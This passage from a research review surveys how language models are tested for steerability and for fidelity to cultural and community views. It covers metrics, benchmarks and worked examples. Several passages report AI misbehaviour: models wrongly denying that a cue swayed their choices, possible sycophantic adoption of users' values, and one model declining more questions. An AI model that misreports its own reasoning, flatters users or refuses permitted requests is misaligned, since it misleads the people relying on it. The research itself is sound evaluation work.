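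Covering more countries doesn't solve this problem. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a dataset can include much of the world and still represent only the majority in each place. Some of the answers may not even have majority support. With five respondents, an answer that two people gave can win if the other three each gave a different one.

Suppose 80% of a country's people wear white to funerals and 20% wear black. A test that accepts only the most common answer would give full marks to a model that always recommends white and none to a model that asks about the family's religion, although asking would be more helpful to everyone in the minority. Training models to do well on such a test would teach them to ignore these people.

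Dev and colleagues give the realistic example of a user who asks about the rituals of a Christian wedding in Kerala, a state in southern India. An answer based on either the most common Indian wedding or Christian weddings in the West would be wrong. They also warn that rewarding models for following dominant norms could reinforce rules that some members of the culture are trying to change. They propose writing down the norms behind each test, so that developers can see them and decide not to follow the harmful ones.

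Ousidhoum and colleagues acknowledge that they equated cultures with places for practical reasons. Some of these places are smaller than countries, including the Basque Country and the Indian state of Assam. Grouping people by language instead would not be reliable. On short-answer questions in Tamil, GPT-4.1 scored 65.2% for Singapore but only 38.6% for Sri Lanka. The model may know more about Singapore, or the Sri Lankan answers may have been harder to match, but an average for "Tamil culture" would have hidden the difference.

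The choice of raters can also leave minorities out. In Pluralis, all the Hindi and Tamil raters for India were Hindu. A Muslim user in Tamil Nadu might be offended by a response that all of them considered appropriate. Parrish and colleagues propose sampling communities within each country and recording how many people in each community find a response acceptable, instead of giving the response one label. That would require far more than three raters per response.

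## Measuring how far a model can be steered

A model's defaults will not suit everyone, but people can ask it to behave differently. A Muslim user in Tamil Nadu could tell an assistant which customs to follow, and a business could put a similar instruction in its system prompt. The simplest tests of steerability measure how much a model's behaviour changes after such an instruction. They don't show whether the new behaviour is right, because a model could change every answer when asked to speak for Tamil Muslims and still get their views wrong.

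### The steerability index

Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, tested six small models on 32 traits, such as agreeableness, political conservatism and appetite for risk. They first asked each model, without special instructions, whether it would say things like "I often start arguments with people". Equal numbers of statements expressed each trait and its opposite, so a model that always said yes would not appear to lean either way. The answers give the unsteered profile, an estimate of how likely the model is to show each trait.

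The researchers then put k statements from one side of the trait into the system prompt, under the line "You abide by the following principles", and asked about other statements. This gives the steered profile. Both profiles are distributions, because a limited number of answers leaves some uncertainty, and the researchers compare them using Wasserstein distance, W. The indices for steering up and down are

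γ⁺ = [W(p, top) − W(p⁺, top)] / W(top, bottom)

γ⁻ = [W(p, bottom) − W(p⁻, bottom)] / W(top, bottom)

Here p is the unsteered profile, and p⁺ and p⁻ are the profiles after steering up and down. "Top" is the profile of a model whose every answer shows the trait, and "bottom" is the profile of a model whose every answer shows the opposite trait. A negative index means the model moved in the opposite direction to the steering.

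If each profile is a single number, W is just the gap between two numbers. Suppose a model starts at 0.7, moves to 0.9 when pushed up, and moves to 0.4 when pushed down. (This example is our own.) Then

γ⁺ = (0.3 − 0.1) / 1 = 0.2

γ⁻ = (0.7 − 0.4) / 1 = 0.3

The model used 67% of the room above it (0.2 of 0.3) and 43% of the room below it (0.3 of 0.7), but it looks easier to push down because it moved further in that direction. Miehling and colleagues describe the index as relative to the available room, but their formula divides by the length of the whole scale. A model that starts at 0.98 can therefore never score more than 0.02 for steering up, however well it follows instructions.

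This matters for the asymmetry they found. With one statement in the prompt, models generally moved further down than up. Llama 3 8B, for example, averaged 0.22 up and 0.56 down. By our calculation, its average starting point across the 32 traits was 0.75, so it used very roughly 90% of the room above and 75% of the room below. Its asymmetry therefore seems to come mostly from where it started. IBM's Granite 7B averaged only 0.05 up and 0.16 down from a starting point of 0.68, which is about 15% and 25% of the room, so this model really did resist. (These percentages are approximate because the published averages cover only some of the traits.)

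Adding statements usually moved a model further, but with diminishing returns. More advanced models levelled off sooner, perhaps because they could infer the request from fewer statements. Sometimes extra statements reduced the effect, especially for Phi-3-medium. Miehling and colleagues suggest that some models may have defences against jailbreaks that fill a prompt with examples, and that these defences could also block ordinary steering. An index therefore needs to be reported with k, the number of statements used.

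### Missing the target and changing other things

The steerability index follows one trait at a time, so it cannot show what else an instruction changed. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measured this by asking models to rewrite texts. Fixed formulas scored each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. These scores place the original text at a point z₀ in what the researchers call a goal-space, the user's target at z*, and the model's rewrite at ẑ. They calculated

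steering error = ‖ẑ − z*‖

miscalibration = (error along the requested direction) / ‖z* − z₀‖

side effects = (error at right angles to that direction) / ‖ẑ − z₀‖

where ‖ ‖ is the straight-line distance. Miscalibration shows whether the model made too much or too little of the change the user wanted. The side-effects measure, which the paper calls orthogonality, shows how much of the model's movement was in directions nobody asked for.

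To take our own example, suppose a text scores 0.2 for both difficulty and formality. The user wants to raise difficulty to 0.6 and leave formality alone, but the rewrite scores 0.5 on both:

steering error = √(0.1² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.32

miscalibration = 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25

side effects = 0.3 / √(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.71

The model made three-quarters of the change the user wanted, along with an equally large change in formality.

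The main test had 2,048 requests, each of which asked the model to change three attributes and leave the fourth alone. The median steering error was 0.429 for GPT-4.1 and 0.452 for Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 0.770 for choosing levels at random. Larger models were better at judging how much to change, but side effects hardly improved. Llama 3.3 70B's median side effect was 0.718, about the same as in the example above. The models tended to make a text more formal when asked only to make it harder to read. Llama's median error was 0.404 when a request moved difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.535 when it moved them in opposite directions.

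Chang and colleagues tried three remedies, one of which was more detailed prompts. These made Llama 3.1 8B better at judging the size of a change, and the best prompt cut its median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. But side effects remained severe, even when the prompt told the model not to change anything else.

Best-of-N sampling, which generates N rewrites and keeps the one with the lowest error, worked better. With four attempts, the same small model reached a median error of 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's with a single attempt. The model could therefore produce suitable rewrites but rarely did. Each further doubling of N lowered the error by at most 0.031. The method also requires a formula for picking the best rewrite. Researchers have one for text length but not for most values.

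The third remedy was to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B using steering error as the penalty. This experiment covered only difficulty and formality, and the table gives means, so the figures are not comparable with the medians above:

| Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
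| After fine-tuning | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Fine-tuning greatly reduced the steering error but not the side effects. The comparison slightly favors the original model, because it returned the text unchanged in 13% of cases, which guarantees no side effects. A version trained only to avoid side effects cut them to 0.025, but its steering error rose to 0.386, higher than before training. A low side-effects score is therefore useful only with evidence that the model also did what the user asked.

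### Political personas in 2026

*Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) is the newest broad comparison of commercial models. It gave seven models 12 political personas, each in a system prompt of 70 to 250 words. Each persona leaned economically left, economically right, socially libertarian or socially authoritarian, at one of three strengths. The models then answered 70 political questions on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

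On a map whose economic and social axes each run from 0 to 100, personas moved the models by an average of 24.0 points for DeepSeek V3.1, 29.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 31.4 for GPT-5, and 33.3 for Kimi K2 and Qwen3.6 Max. The uncertainty ranges of neighbouring models overlap, so the exact order means little. The persona accounted for about 88% of the variation in economic scores and 93% in social scores, while the choice of model accounted for less than 3%. These high percentages are partly explained by the personas, which were designed to span the political range. A neutral persona as long as the strongest ones moved DeepSeek by only 4 points, so prompt length didn't cause the larger movements.

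Bućan and colleagues conclude that asymmetries in how far models move left or right reflect their starting point rather than one direction being easier. The strongest right-wing persona moved the models 52 points on average, compared with 38 for the strongest left-wing one, but six of the seven models started on the economic left. The left-wing persona also brought the models closer to its target, within 8 points compared with 11 for the right-wing persona.

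That explanation works for economics but probably not for the separate scale from authority (0) to liberty (100). The models started at about 56 on that scale. The strongest authoritarian persona moved them down by 50 points, and the strongest libertarian one moved them up by 29. By our calculation, those shifts covered 89% of the distance to 0 and 67% of the distance to 100, so an asymmetry remains after allowing for the starting point. It could still come from the wording of the personas, since it is hard to write two opposite personas that are equally forceful.

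Stronger instructions didn't always produce stronger effects. Five of the seven models gave less left-wing economic answers under the most radical left-wing persona than under the next most radical one. The cause could be a safeguard, a reaction to an overwrought prompt, or a limit of the questionnaire, and the experiment can't show which.

Personas also affected positions they didn't specify. In a follow-up, Bućan and colleagues used personas that combined economic positions with positions on government authority but left out social traditions. The models' social scores still varied by 32 to 62 points across the four personas, and all seven models became socially traditional when told to be right-wing and authoritarian. Some of this may come from questions that measure more than one thing. Qwen, Grok, GPT-5 and Kimi reached all four combinations, while Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini stayed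 closer to the middle. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) also reports that models had trouble with unusual combinations. Those given an "Authoritarian-Left" persona followed the "Left" half much more reliably than the "Authoritarian" half.

Bućan and colleagues ran their tests in May 2026, so the results don't cover the leading assistants of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

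### Cues that backfire

People also influence models without writing a persona. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) added short cues to moral questions, such as a remark that the user would prefer to save one group of people rather than another. They asked each question without a cue, with a cue towards option A, and with a matching cue towards option B. The models included GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2.

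Across three benchmarks, the cues changed how often models chose an option by an average of 12 to 18 percentage points. Repeating the questions without a cue changed it by only 1 to 3 points. The two opposite cues often had unequal effects, even where a model had shown no clear preference. This happened in 44% of such cases when models chose whom to save, and in 39% on BBQ, a benchmark of social stereotypes. On DailyDilemmas, which has more realistic everyday choices, it happened in only 9%.

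In the life-saving test, 18% of the statistically significant effects went against the cue, as did 11% on BBQ and almost none on DailyDilemmas. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off, the figure on BBQ was 73%. A steerability index must therefore record the direction of a change as well as its size, or it would count these failures as steerability.

Asking models how a cue affected them cannot replace measuring the change. Blandfort and colleagues asked models about a sample of these choices. In 78% of the cases where the cue had backfired, the models correctly identified it but denied that it had affected them. Letting models reason before choosing weakened the effect of emotional appeals and users' preferences, but strengthened the effect of examples.

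### What the tests show about values

Yes/no questions are an easy way to test whether an instruction changes which statements a model endorses, but they are weaker evidence that the model has taken on a set of values. Before any steering, Llama 3 8B scored 0.99 for political liberalism and 0.58 for political conservatism in Miehling and colleagues' test, and these scores don't fit a coherent outlook. Making a model choose one label may also exaggerate its steerability by turning a mixed view into a definite one, as Bućan and colleagues acknowledge.

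Changes in style are easy to measure, because anyone can recalculate a text's length or reading difficulty and see the side effects of steering. But a model that can rewrite a letter about car-free streets in simpler words may be unable to argue for keeping the cars. Researchers could apply the same geometry to values and check, for instance, whether an instruction to prioritize people with limited mobility also changes a model's position on taxes. They would first need a trustworthy way to score each value in free text.

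*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) scores open-ended answers. A model judge rates each answer from 0 to 4 on how well it expresses a target personality trait, sentiment or language feature, how well it follows the user's request, and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that displays the trait but ignores the question scores low. Prompting raised Gemma 2 9B's score from 0.81 to about 3.1, while the best method of altering its internal activations raised it to 2.56.

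The most specific targets in this benchmark require a particular word, such as "hooray" to express enthusiasm. It is easy to check whether the word appears, but its presence is poor evidence that the answer is enthusiastic. A model may also be easiest to steer towards an exaggerated version of a trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), which steered two models through their activations, found that exaggerated and attention-grabbing styles were among the easiest to produce.

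### When a model should resist

A low steerability score isn't always a fault, because developers deliberately limit what users can change. OpenAI has hard rules, mostly to prevent serious harm, that no user or developer can override. Defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity rank below these rules, and only an explicit instruction can change them. Tone and style can change in response to hints as well. Under these rules, the facts in an answer should not change because a user remarks in passing that the climate isn't warming, but they could change if the user asks for a speech by a character who believes this.

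Anthropic doesn't want Claude to play a controversial figure in a hurtful way, but it also counts refusing clearly hypothetical scenarios or fiction as a fault. A political persona in a questionnaire could be acceptable or not, depending on what the model would have to say. Testers should therefore score requests that the developer allows separately from those it forbids, since a model that doesn't shift its answers for a forbidden request has responded correctly.

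Resistance may also be accidental. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) tested models with prompts that favoured either government power or individual rights. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted them in English, but its answers varied much more in other languages, while Gemma 3 27B was highly steerable in every language tested. A deliberate limit would presumably apply in all languages, so Claude's resistance in English looks more like a result of uneven training. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) argues that post-training pulls models back towards a generic, accommodating assistant even when a system prompt specifies a different persona, which could also cause unintended resistance.

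The intended limits on steering also change over time. OpenAI revised its Model Spec in August 2026, partly to clarify how models should handle false premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists another revision in October that covered personalisation and default behaviour. Whether a model is right to resist a particular attempt to steer it could therefore depend on which version of the spec applies.

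## Checking that a steered model represents the intended group

Steerability indices show how far a model's answers move, but not whether they end up closer to the views of the group it is meant to represent. Wu and Bodhwani emphasize "fidelity to the specified condition, not simply whether the output changes". To test fidelity, researchers need to compare answers from real members of the group with the model's answers before and after steering.

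### Distance before and after

The improvement from steering is

improvement = d(H, M₀) − d(H, M₁)

Here H is the group's answer shares, M₀ is the model's shares without the instruction, M₁ is its shares with the instruction, and d is a distance such as total variation. A positive result means steering brought the model closer to the group.

Suppose 80% of a group support a proposal and 20% oppose it. Without an instruction, a model supports it half the time. When told to answer as the group would, it supports it every time. (This example is our own.) The distances are

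before: ½ (|0.8 − 0.5| + |0.2 − 0.5|) = 0.3

after: ½ (|0.8 − 1.0| + |0.2 − 0.0|) = 0.2

The improvement is 0.1, so the model passes the test, but it no longer gives the answer that one in five members of the group would give. Suppose the whole population splits evenly between the two answers. The 80% of the group who give the majority answer are then 30 percentage points above the population, but the steered model gives that answer 100% of the time, which widens the gap to 50 points and caricatures the group.

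A model that moved only from 50% to 60% support would also end up 0.2 from the group and get the same score, but it would have undershot, shrinking a difference of 30 points to 10. Researchers therefore need to report whether a model overshot or undershot, as well as how close it came.

They also need a simple baseline for comparison. For example, Khan and colleagues' steered models predicted a country's answers less accurately than answers from people in other countries did.

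### Controls for a sound test

Researchers should repeat the test with paraphrased instructions. "Answer as a retired farmer" and "You farmed until you retired" describe the same person, so an improvement that appears with only one of them is weak evidence that the model represents retired farmers' views.

Questions on which groups agree can reveal whether a steered model invents differences between them. Suppose 90% of both younger and older residents want more benches. If the model puts support at 90% when steered to represent older residents but 55% when steered to represent younger ones, it has produced an age gap that doesn't exist among the residents.

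When researchers tune a model on examples from particular groups, they should also test combinations of attributes that were not in the examples. A model tuned on young city dwellers and old villagers may have only memorised how those two groups answer. Comparing its answers for young villagers with those of real young villagers would show whether it learned anything more general, provided the survey includes enough of them.

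Steering can also damage other abilities, so researchers should measure general knowledge or reasoning before and after. Finally, they can score the model against a group it wasn't steered towards. If steering a model towards India brings it just as close to Brazil, little of the improvement is specific to India.

### Matching online communities

Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *STEER-BENCH*, tested whether models could adopt the outlook of communities on Reddit. They chose 30 pairs of contrasting forums, such as one for parents and one for people who don't want children. For each topic that both forums discussed, GPT-4o read 50 comments from each, with the forums' names hidden. It then wrote multiple-choice questions and picked the answer each community would give. The benchmark has about 5,500 items, each pairing a question with one community's answer.

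The table shows the percentage of items that some of the 13 models answered correctly:

| Model | No context | Community's name | 12 example answers | Name and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.9 | 60.7 | 64.3 | 64.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 54.5 | 60.9 | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54.3 | 62.0 | 60.2 | 59.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42.1 | 33.0 | 34.0 | 36.6 |

These models are now old, but the results are still useful. Steering made the smallest Llama model worse and improved the larger ones by less than ten points. Giving models examples helped most of them more than naming the community did. However, GPT-4o wrote the examples and the test questions in the same replies, so some examples may have contained hints to the answers.

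The scores without context are surprisingly high. When two paired communities give different answers, a model that doesn't know which one it represents can be right for only one of them, so it can score at most 50% on those questions. By our calculation, Llama's 54.9% overall means that the paired communities share an answer on at least about a tenth of the questions. Reporting those shared-answer questions separately would show whether steering made models give different answers where the communities agree.

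Chen and colleagues report human accuracy of 81%, about 15 points above the best models. The comparison is doubtful because the people chose between two options while the models chose among four, and because the paper elsewhere reports 0.815 as a Cohen's kappa, which is not a percentage of correct answers.

Scoring a model against a single correct answer per community also rewards caricature. If 80% of a forum's members hold a view, a model that always expresses that view will agree with a randomly chosen member 80% of the time, while a model that matches the forum's 80/20 split will agree only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

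### Countries that differ too much or too little

Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, measured caricature and flattening directly. For each question, they average the answer shares of all the countries. Cultural divergence (CD) is the mean Jensen-Shannon divergence between each country's shares and that average. They then calculate

CDP = CD of the model's answers / CD of people's answers,

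as a percentage. A score below 100% means that the model flattens the differences between countries, and a score above 100% means that it exaggerates them. The score changes roughly with the square of the differences. When the researchers moved real countries' answers 40% of the way towards the average, CDP fell to about 35%.

They had four open-weight models simulate 300 people per country. The models answered six World Values Survey questions for six countries and a 50-item personality questionnaire for three. These are the results for Qwen3.5-27B on the values questions:

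| What the prompt contained | Divergence from people's answers | CDP |
|---|---|---|
| Country only | 0.247 | 439% |
| Country and a short character sketch | 0.123 | 61% |
| Country and a detailed personal profile | 0.085 | 27% |

The detailed profiles scored best on the usual measure of fidelity but erased the most difference between countries. The other models showed a similar pattern. Across all the models and both surveys, CDP was 184 to 501% with the country alone and 14 to 59% with detailed profiles.

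The prompt design may explain much of this. All 300 simulated people in a country received the same country-only prompt, so their answers probably clustered together and made countries look further apart. The researchers drew the demographic and personality attributes in the detailed profiles from the same list for every country, which would make simulated Kenyans and Germans more alike.

As in Liu and colleagues' study, a simple average of the countries scores better than a model. Giving every country the six-country average would give a divergence of 0.022, about a quarter of the best result in the table, even though it would remove every national difference.

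CDP is also incomplete, because it measures the size of differences but not their direction. A model could swap India's answers with Australia's and still score 100%. Gemma 3 4B scored 99% with the character sketches, yet its divergence from people's answers was 0.331, much worse than any result in the table. Chae and colleagues therefore present CDP as a supplement to fidelity measures.

### Training a model for each country

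Agarwal and colleagues used PLURAL for a before-and-after test. They trained separate versions of Llama 3.1 8B for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. Each version responded to 900 dilemmas, such as whether to pay bonuses equally or by merit. GPT-5 Mini scored the responses from 1 to 7 on the nine dimensions of the GLOBE study, and the researchers compared the averages with each country's profile.

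Training reduced the average error by between 15.7% for Japan and 27.7% for India, where it fell from 1.30 to 0.94 points. Telling the original model the user's country reduced the error by only 1.4 to 6.3%, which could be due to chance. But this was a weak form of steering, because the prompt didn't ask the model to answer as people from that country would.

The researchers ran two of the checks that such a test needs. The Brazilian version scored 63.7% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the original scored 63.2%, so training had not damaged that knowledge. They also showed 104 people in India, Brazil and Japan pairs of unlabelled responses from the original and trained models and asked which was more typical of their country's values. People favoured the trained version 72% of the time in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, where the result was not statistically significant. The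 researchers used the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' scores differed most, so people would probably notice less difference on ordinary requests.

The trained versions remained similar to each other. The five countries' GLOBE profiles were 0.494 points apart on average, but the five versions were only 0.089 points apart, or 18% as much. By our calculation, the Indian version must have moved at least 0.36 points to reduce its error as much as it did, about four times the average distance between versions. Much of the improvement may therefore come from a shift that all five versions shared. Scoring each version against the other countries' profiles would help to test this.

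The training method was partly responsible. Agarwal and colleagues had trained the models to prefer one response over another. When they instead trained them to imitate the preferred responses, the models kept 23% of the spread between countries after one pass through the data and 30% after two. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) also found that improving cultural alignment substantially reduced diversity, because it pushed models towards majority preferences.

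### Norms that people dispute

National averages also hide disagreement about when people should follow a norm. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) wrote scenarios in which a norm conflicts with someone's preference. At a dinner in India, for example, a guest might be expected to wait for the host but want to start while the food is hot. A model has to choose between following the norm and allowing the preference.

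The researchers also asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States what they would do and what would be socially appropriate. People agreed with each other least about scenarios set in their own country. A model that gives one confident answer on behalf of Indians might therefore convince foreigners more easily than Indians.

Some models often chose the majority's answer but poorly matched the share of people who held it. Qwen 3 4B, for example, did well at picking the majority's view of what was appropriate, but was the worst of the models at matching the share of people who would allow the preference. Models' answers were also a poor guide to which scenarios divided people. The highest correlation between variation in a model's answers and disagreement among people was 0.24, for GPT-5.4 mini.

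Borah and colleagues then gave the models each participant's country and demographic details. The error in the share allowing the preference fell from 0.278 to 0.217 for OLMo 2 7B and from 0.188 to 0.146 for Qwen. But it rose from 0.092 to 0.128 for DeepSeek 7B, and slightly for Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-5.4 mini. So the same kind of instruction can make some models more faithful and others less faithful. The individual figures are rough because the 4,098 human judgments average only 65 per scenario, spread over five countries.

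### Labels, examples and written profiles

A demographic label is only one way to tell a model whom to represent. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) compared demographic details with examples of a person's past judgments and with a value profile, a short written description of what the person seems to care about. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the profiles from the same examples. One profile for the DICES safety ratings included "High tolerance for offensive language".

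The researchers trained versions of Gemma 2 9B to predict a person's other judgments from each kind of description. They measured how much a description helped as

usable information = prediction loss without it − prediction loss with it,

where the loss is higher when the model gives a low probability to the person's actual answer.

Examples were the most informative in the four largest datasets, and the profiles kept over 70% of the examples' usable information. (In one of these datasets, ValuePrism, the "people" are values, such as a particular right or duty.) Demographic details usually added little, except in OpinionQA, where they included political affiliation, a strong predictor of answers to political questions. Combining profiles with demographic details generally worked best.

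Sorensen and colleagues also grouped people by profile. In DICES, just two groups kept 60% of the usable information and predicted safety ratings better than country did. One group was more tolerant of offensive language. A four-group split cut across all the demographic categories, but in OpinionQA the groups largely separated liberals from conservatives. A label can therefore work well for a question that divides people along the same lines, yet give a model almost no information about another question.

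Both descriptions have practical drawbacks. Using examples means collecting a person's judgments first. A profile is easier to read and correct, but several values could explain the same judgments, so the model that writes it may guess wrongly. The advantage of examples may also depend on post-training. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025) reports that current instruction tuning makes models worse at adapting to subjective judgments. The profile study's predictions came from a pretrained model that the researchers had trained for the task.

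### Matching answers for different reasons

Even a model that gives the right answers may reach them differently from the people it represents. Suppose a bank approves loans on income alone, while a model looks only at postcodes, and the two methods agree for 90% of applicants. The model matches 90% of the bank's decisions, but it hasn't adopted the bank's policy and could fail badly in a new city. (This example is our own.)

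Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, tested for such differences. They used logistic regression to estimate how much weight an organisation and a model each gave to the facts of a case, and compared the two lists of weights b using cosine similarity:

similarity = (b_org · b_model) / (‖b_org‖ ‖b_model‖)

A score of 1 means they weighted the facts in the same proportions, 0 means their weights were unrelated, and −1 means the weights were opposite. In the loan example, the score would be about 0.

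The researchers first used 1,000 rulings by the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial. Without guidance, ten models' similarity to the court's weights ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4 nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4 mini. Models with weights closer to the court's also predicted its rulings more accurately, with a correlation of 0.85. Describing the court's weights in the prompt raised GPT-5.4 nano's similarity by 0.91 and Claude Haiku 4.5's by 0.68, but made little difference to models that were already close.

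The results were different for historical German credit decisions. DeepSeek V3.2 approved 5.5% of applicants and GPT-5.4 mini approved 68%, yet their accuracy was similar, at 52.5% and 48.3%. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference. But both models were close to guessing, so the results don't show a model matching an organisation's answers for the wrong reasons. The court results suggest that when a model can do the task, matching the answers often goes with matching the reasons.

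Describing the bank's policy made the models rely more on factors such as the length of the loan, but not on sex and marital status or on whether the applicant was a foreign worker, which the bank had also used. Weller and Barkett couldn't tell whether the models were resisting discrimination or were bad at adopting the policy. Greater similarity to the bank would not necessarily have been an improvement.

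Asking models for their reasons could not replace estimating the weights. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8% of cases, although the estimated weight that models gave it was lower than the bank's. The estimates are also limited because they cover only the facts the researchers coded and assume each fact adds separately to the decision.

### Speaking for a group by label

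Some people would object to using a label to make a model speak for a group, even if the model reproduced the group's answers perfectly and for the right reasons.

One objection is that the label may not fit the person, as with the wheelchair user who favours car-free streets. Sorensen and colleagues add that people have some choice over their values but not over the country they are born in, so they think it may be fairer to represent people by values they endorse. They accept that circumstances shape values too, and that an inferred profile could expose beliefs someone wants to keep private. Letting people write or edit their own profiles would reduce both problems.

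A model that accurately represents a group may also repeat its prejudices. PLURAL includes arguments that men have more right to jobs than women, because some survey respondents expressed that view. Training barely changed the models' responses on gender equality, perhaps because of their earlier safety training. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether a closer match would have been faithful representation or harmful bias.

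But refusing to describe groups has drawbacks. A model that ignores national tendencies may give everyone advice that suits only some countries, and a survey designer has good reason to want an estimate of how older residents will answer.

Simulating a group is hardest to justify when the simulation replaces people who could speak for themselves. For example, a council might consult a model that simulates residents with limited mobility about car-free streets. The model may correctly predict how the real residents would answer a survey, but that doesn't give the council their consent. Real residents could raise a problem that the survey never mentioned, change their minds after hearing the plan, or refuse to support it.

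The wording of an answer also affects whether readers can check it and see disagreement within the group. "About 80% of this group supported the plan in last year's survey" gives a source and shows that about 20% did not support it. "As a member of this group, I support the plan" omits both the source and the disagreement.

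## Measuring models under conditions of real use

Most of the tests described so far question a model through a programming interface, where researchers can fix its version and choose its system prompt, but the public uses products built around these models. A product may add its own instructions, remember earlier conversations, search the web and change without notice, so the model may behave differently for users than it did in the tests.

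### What a product adds

A product's system prompt can change its political balance and the perspective it takes. Bućan and colleagues found that political personas had large effects, though few products have prompts that partisan. Memory can pull responses towards the user's own views, as it did slightly for ChatGPT users before the 2026 midterms.

Knowing the user's location could improve a model's cultural fit, but could also lead it to assume that the user agrees with the local majority. Merely telling a model the user's country made little difference in Agarwal and colleagues' test. Web search could affect cultural knowledge, political balance and the range of views in a response. OpenAI's main bias test left out search, so it doesn't show how ChatGPT behaves when it draws on news sites. Long conversations give users more chances to reveal a belief, and models cover fewer opposing views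 once a user has done so.

An update can change all of these properties at once. On the MSQA quiz, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 declined about twice as many questions as Opus 4.6. Testers could tell those versions apart by name, but a company can also change a product's model or system prompt without announcing it. Two testers might then get different results without knowing why.

Tools let a model act as an agent, carrying out a task in several steps. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents' values with 4,335 tasks in which two values conflict. A model judge scored how far an agent's actions expressed each value. The researchers ran three models in four kinds of agent software, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Compared with a basic setup, Codex lowered GPT-5.4's score for closed-mindedness from 5.96 to 3.29 but raised Kimi K2.5's from 4.18 to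 7.67. Testers therefore can't apply one standard correction for the software.

Dong and colleagues say that changing the software matters about as much as changing the model. In 74% of cases, a model's score for a single value varied by more than one point depending on the software, while average scores varied by 0.33 to 1.25 points between models. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the software, because averages over several values vary less than scores for one value. For example, the 14 models' scores for privacy alone ranged from 2.3 to 4.9 in the basic setup.

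How users steer an agent may also matter. When a prompt told the three models to rank five moral values in a new order, they put an average of 1.3 values in the right place. By our calculation, a random order would get one right on average. With the instructions embedded in the agent software as a "skill", the models averaged 3.7, although this figure uses the best software for each model.

### Values in real conversations

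Companies can study how a product behaves by analysing its users' conversations. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, randomly sampled 700,000 Claude conversations from one week in February 2025. About 91% were with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A Claude model removed conversations that mainly concerned facts, leaving 308,210. Claude then listed the values that seemed to guide each response and those the user had stated, and classified whether the response supported or resisted the user's values. Human reviewers checked a sample and judged the extracted values accurate 98.8% of the time.

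The researchers found 3,307 different values in Claude's responses. The most common were helpfulness, in 23.4% of conversations, and professionalism, in 22.9%. Claude supported the user's values in 42.7% of conversations and resisted them in 5.4%. The last two percentages include conversations in which the classifier found no user values. Excluding those conversations, we calculate that the figures rise to 66% and 8%. Strong resistance typically occurred when users wanted harmful or unethical content.

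When Claude supported a user's values, it expressed one of the same values in 20.1% of cases. Huang and colleagues could not say whether this was appropriate or sycophantic. A user who values honesty may be getting honest advice, but a model that adopts every user's outlook would produce the same pattern.

Studies like this can find behaviour that no tester thought to look for, and this one uncovered possible attempts to bypass Claude's safeguards. But it has no human data to compare Claude's responses with, so it cannot measure pluralism or cultural fit. For example, if a response about car-free streets were labelled "accessibility" and "transparency", the labels would not show which residents' views it left out. Using Claude to label its own responses may also introduce bias. The method needs real usage data, so it cannot test a model before release.

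Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, from July 2026, compares the values that Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 express in 309,815 conversations across 20 languages. The researchers grouped these values into 339 broader ones and found that responses varied along four dimensions, including deference to the user versus caution. They adjusted for the task, the topic and the user's stated values.

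Opus 4.7 was 0.33 standard deviations more cautious than Opus 4.6. By our calculation, if scores follow a normal distribution, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Opus 4.6 conversation about 59% of the time. One user might not notice that difference, but it could affect many people. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian, so a Hindi speaker might get a kinder assessment of the same business plan than a Russian speaker.

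Anthropic doesn't know how much of this variation users want. Warmth might suit conversational norms in Hindi, or Hindi speakers might not be getting the criticism they need. The four dimensions explain only 15% of the remaining variation between conversations. As The Decoder points out, a Claude model assigned the labels, and Anthropic couldn't fully rule out that the model labelled some languages differently.

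### Whether stated values predict behaviour

Few researchers can analyse private conversations, so a questionnaire that predicted a model's advice would be useful. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether questionnaires can do this, using eight open-weight models and 104 real requests. Some requests were written to chatbots, and others asked people for advice. Each had five possible responses, many of which earlier research had linked to particular values. The researchers calculated how likely each model was to write each response, and used these likelihoods to rank ten values.

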